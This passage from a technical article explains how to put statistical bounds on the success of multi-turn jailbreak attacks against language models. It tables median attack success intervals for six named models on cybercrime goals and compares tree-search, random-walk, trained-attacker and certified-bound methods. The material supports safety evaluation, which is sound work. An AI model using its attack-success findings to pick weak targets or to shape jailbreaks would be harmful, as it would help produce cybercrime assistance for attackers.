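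They use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) also applies to single prompts. If x of n independent draws succeed, the lower bound is the success rate at which x or more successes would have a 2.5% probability, and the upper bound is the rate at which x or fewer would. The interval runs from 19.5% to 46.7% for 16 successes in 50 draws, and from 0% to 7.1% for no successes in 50.

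### Bounds for six models

Wang and colleagues tested 28 chemical and biological goals and 40 cybercrime goals. The table gives the median lower and upper bounds for the cybercrime goals, in percent.

| Target | Random, with jailbreak prompts | Plain path | Targeted path | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0.0–7.1 | 0.1–10.6 | 0.1–10.6 | 0.0–7.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5 | 12.3–37.1 | 19.5–46.7 | 19.5–46.7 |
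| GPT-oss-120B | 8.6–31.4 | 22.9–50.8 | 30.9–59.7 | 31.8–60.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.4–66.3 | 26.4–54.8 | 43.2–71.8 | 39.3–68.2 |
| Mistral Large | 65.2–89.2 | 40.3–69.1 | 53.3–80.5 | 56.5–83.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5 | 47.2–75.3 | 54.3–81.3 | 54.3–81.3 |

The bounds depend heavily on how the tester draws the conversations, even though the query pools are the same. The random method with jailbreak prompts was the most dangerous of the four for DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral Large, but the least dangerous for Claude Sonnet 4. On the chemical and biological goals, all four methods gave Claude Sonnet 4 the same median interval of 0.1% to 10.6%, which corresponds to one success in 50.

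Comparing the two path methods comes closest to testing query selection, because the targeted version restricts the last query to queries near the goal. Across both sets of goals, this restriction raised the median bounds in nine of twelve comparisons, left two unchanged and lowered one. Wang and colleagues conclude that an attacker can gain by shaping the final step. But the walk starts from the last query and works backwards, so changing that query also changes the earlier conversation, and part of the gain may come from the context.

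Each goal has its own 95% interval, and the table shows medians over 40 of these intervals. DeepSeek-R1's 72.1% means that the lower bound was at least about that high for half of the cybercrime goals. It is not a 95% lower bound for cybercrime requests in general. The intervals also account only for random variation in which conversations were sampled. If the judge makes mistakes, the intervals describe how often it reports a failure, not how often the model fails, and a single reported failure in 50 conversations could easily be an error.

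Wang and colleagues also compare their bounds with the share of the 100 queries that succeed when sent alone. For Claude Sonnet 4 on cybercrime, the lower bound exceeded that share by more than 5 percentage points in 95 of 160 combinations of goal and method. They take this as evidence that single-turn tests underestimate risk. However, a five-query conversation gives the target five chances to fail, so its success rate could be higher even if context had no effect. Against a baseline of fixed five-query conversations, the lower bound was more than 5 points higher in only 16 of the 160 combinations.

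### Three different claims about robustness

Tree searches and random walks support different claims, which reports of red-team results can easily confuse. Using p(h, q) for the probability that query q succeeds after context h, one can distinguish these:

1. Some query succeeds after this context. At least one q has a p(h, q) above zero, or above a threshold that the tester chooses.
2. A query drawn from a stated distribution succeeds with probability p. This is the average of p(h, q) over the distribution.
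3. No query succeeds after this context. For every possible q, p(h, q) is below some very small limit. The limit cannot normally be zero, because a language model's sampling leaves a small chance of almost any reply.

One correctly judged failure is enough to show that some query succeeds, no matter how many attempts the search took or whether they were independent. Showing that the query succeeds frequently requires a retest. For models whose output probabilities are available, Nazeri and colleagues offer stronger evidence. Their algorithm explores the possible replies to one prompt word by word, looks for harmful ones, and adds up the probabilities of those it finds. The sum is a lower bound on the true probability of a harmful reply, even if the algorithm missed other harmful replies. When failures are rare, ordinary sampling often gives a lower bound of zero.

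To estimate the success rate for a distribution, the tester needs independent draws from it. Suppose the tester freezes a conversation in which the shop chatbot has talked about the town's history, draws 300 questions at random from a very large collection of ordinary customer questions, and sends each one once. The chatbot never names a rival. If its true failure rate for such questions were p, the probability of seeing no failure would be (1 − p)^300. Setting this equal to 5% gives

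p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. C3LLM uses a two-sided interval, which leaves only 2.5% for the upper end and gives a bound of 1.2%. Either bound applies to questions from that collection, asked after that conversation. Neither would hold if the tester had sent 30 questions ten times each, since those replies would not be independent.

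The calculation does not apply to a query that an attacker finds by searching. Suppose one question in 10,000 always makes the chatbot name a rival, and the others never do. The average failure rate is then 0.01%, but an attacker who finds that question succeeds every time. A sample of 300 random draws has a 97% chance of missing it.

Sampling or a failed search cannot prove that no query succeeds, because an untried query might still work. Wang and colleagues argue that a large enough space of conversations contains a catastrophic one for any language model. They therefore consider its existence useless for comparing models and measure probabilities instead.

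A mathematical guarantee could in principle rule out every query in a defined set. In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) define robustness over k turns as the lowest probability, across all permitted attackers, that every reply stays safe. Multiplying the worst-case safety rates for single turns gives a valid lower bound, but it weakens quickly. If the target stays safe with at least 95% probability per turn, the bound is 60% after ten turns and 8% after fifty. The paper obtains higher bounds by grouping similar stages of a conversation and treating moves within and between groups separately.

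For five turns, the resulting bounds range from 28% for Vicuna to 55% for GPT-4o, and GPT-4o's falls to 32% for ten turns. These bounds assume an attacker who can change only about five characters in each reference message. For the shop chatbot, the guarantee would cover misspellings of "Who else sells shoes here?" but not a different question. Liu and colleagues state that the guarantee doesn't formally cover attacks such as Crescendo, although GPT-4o stayed safe in 78% of their five-turn conversations with a Crescendo-style attack. They also estimate the worst-case rates from samples, using groups based on ordinary safe conversations, so even for small edits the published figures are less certain than the theorem behind them.

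The table shows which claims each method can support, assuming that the judge is correct.

| Method | Some query succeeds | A drawn query succeeds with probability p | No query succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLAGUE | Yes, if a search succeeds | Only for complete, independent searches | No |
| EMBER | Yes, if a message succeeds | Yes, for the trained writer's messages | No |
| DialTree-RPO | Yes, if a conversation succeeds | Yes, for the trained attacker's conversations | No |
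| C3LLM | Yes, if a sampled conversation succeeds | Yes, for conversations drawn by the stated rule | No |
| Bounds of Liu and colleagues | No | No | Only a limit on the failure rate, for small edits |

A trained attacker appears in the middle column because, once training ends, it is a rule for drawing messages. DialTree-RPO succeeded on 142 of 200 goals against Claude Sonnet 4, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 64% to 77% for its success rate if the goals are a random sample of similar ones. That interval doesn't account for variation between training runs. If the same attacker failed in all 300 independent conversations with a newer model, the tester could put its success rate on that model below about 1%, but an attacker trained against the newer model might still succeed.
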